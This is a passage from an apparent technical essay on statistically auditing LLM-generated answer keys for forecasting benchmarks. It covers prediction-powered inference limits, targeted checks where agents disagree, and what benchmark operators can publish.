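Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent it evaluates, no unbiased correction based on a random audit can more than double the effective number of checked labels. Even with unlimited model-made labels, 100 checks then give an estimate no more precise than 200 checks would give alone.

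The best possible saving is a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agent's true marks and the marks it gets from the judge. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 questions and the judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, all ten fall on questions that the agent got right, so the judge marks 20 answers wrong, half of them falsely. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. As the agent and judge both approach perfect accuracy, the factor approaches two but never exceeds it. The factor is much lower, at most 1.125, if the agent is right on every question that the judge gets right, as in the full-reversal result, because the judge then marks none of the agent's real mistakes wrong.

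In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

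A resolver that can read later news is usually much more accurate than a forecaster. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes only a fraction $f$ of the agent's mistakes, the limit rises to $2/f$. Suppose an agent's forecasts are on the wrong side of 50% on a fifth of questions and the resolver gets 2% of labels wrong. The limit is then 20, but the actual factor is about 8.5 if the resolver's errors are unrelated to the agent's. With 5% of labels wrong, the actual factor falls to about 3.7.

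Access to later news doesn't help where the news never reported the answer. In the earlier example, 40% of the labels on database questions were wrong. An agent that got 80% of those questions right would be more accurate than the resolver, so the limit of two would apply to that topic.

Using the resolver's labels may also reduce the number of checks needed only slightly when two agents are being compared, because the labels must be accurate enough to measure the difference between their scores. FutureSearch's resampling results imply that the difference between GPT-5's and GPT-5 Mini's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions, hardly more than the 0.085 standard deviation of the error from wrong labels in the worked example. Combining 100 checks with the resolver's other labels would then be only as precise as about 130 checks alone. If the two agents' forecasts had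 been 10 points apart on the mislabelled questions instead of 30, the combination would be as precise as about 700 checks.

### Checking where the agents disagree

The limit assumes that auditors choose questions uniformly at random. They can do better by favoring questions where the two agents' forecasts are far apart, since checks are most useful there by the reversal identity. The operator knows these differences before the audit begins.

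Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to target checks without biasing the estimate. Each question gets its own chance $\pi_i$ of a check, and the operator divides any discrepancy found by that chance:

$$\hat G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(g_i^{*}-g_i)\right)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if the auditor checked question $i$ and 0 otherwise. If every question has the same chance $\pi_i$ of being checked, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès recommend making $\pi_i$ proportional to the expected size of the error. For two forecasters, that means the auditor is more likely to check a question when their forecasts differ more and when the resolver is more likely to get it wrong.

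Suppose two agents are 30 points apart on 300 of 1,500 questions and five points apart on the other 1,200, and all 30 wrong labels are among the 300. The auditor doesn't know where the wrong labels are and allocates 100 checks in proportion to the differences. The 300 questions get 60 checks, so each has a 20% chance of being checked. The other 1,200 get 40 checks, a 3.3% chance each. On average, the auditor finds six wrong labels. Counting each one five times, because it had a one-in-five chance of being checked, gives the correct total of 30. The uncorrected error rate in the sample, six in 100, is three times the true rate of 2%.

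The standard error of the correction falls from 0.0082 to 0.0044. Reducing it to 0.003, the level needed to settle a gap of 0.006, would take about 175 checks and 38 hours instead of 520 checks and 113 hours. The saving would be smaller if the wrong labels were spread evenly. Questions with small differences still need some chance of being checked, since they can contain errors too.

Using the resolver's own doubts to choose which answers to check is riskier. According to *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026), Gligorić and colleagues used a model's stated confidence to decide which items people should label. The 131 FutureSearch questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would be obvious candidates, and checking them all would take about 28 hours. But unanimous answers can also be wrong, so they need a reasonable share of the checks.

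*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) and *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) study how to find the best model with few human labels. Both include baselines that use disagreement between candidate models to choose which items people should label. Finding the best model is a different goal from estimating its lead, and a method that labels only the disputed items can't give an unbiased estimate of every model's score. Nobody seems to have published a targeted audit of a forecasting benchmark's answer key.

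### What a benchmark can publish

Most reporting advice so far concerns models that grade answers. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected score with an interval that covers uncertainty from both the test and the checked labels. Fiedler's checklist also asks researchers to report the grading model's error rates on each model's answers, state whether the models share a correction, and make a weaker claim when those error rates differ between models. For a forecasting benchmark, the equivalent error rates would be the resolver's, measured separately on the questions each agent got right and those it got wrong.

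Outsiders can calculate these figures if the operator publishes each agent's forecast on every question along with the audit results. The audit file should include the questions where the checker agreed with the label. It should also give each question's chance of selection, because the weights depend on that chance. The operator should also name the exact resolver model and publish its instructions, the dates of its searches, and saved copies of the pages it relied on. The saved pages let a reader tell whether the resolver misread a source or never found it.

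Individual votes are useful even without checked labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the pattern of disagreement between judges to prove that at least one is below a stated accuracy. In one example with 25 comparisons, the verdict counts alone showed that two judges couldn't both be better than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. The method can't identify the worse judge, and agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate.

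The same reasoning applies to the counts that Bosse and colleagues published. The Gemini agent with the different prompt disagreed with each of the other two on at least 100 questions. Two opposite answers can't both be right, so at least one agent in each pair must have been wrong on 50 or more questions, about 3.3% of the set. That figure applies to the individual votes, and the final labels may be more accurate.

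The operator can also publish the ranking under a second answer key, made by another company's model. If the two keys differ on 60 questions, a person could check all 60 in about 13 hours and correct whichever key was wrong. The operator would still need to check a random sample of the remaining questions, because both models may have missed the same events.
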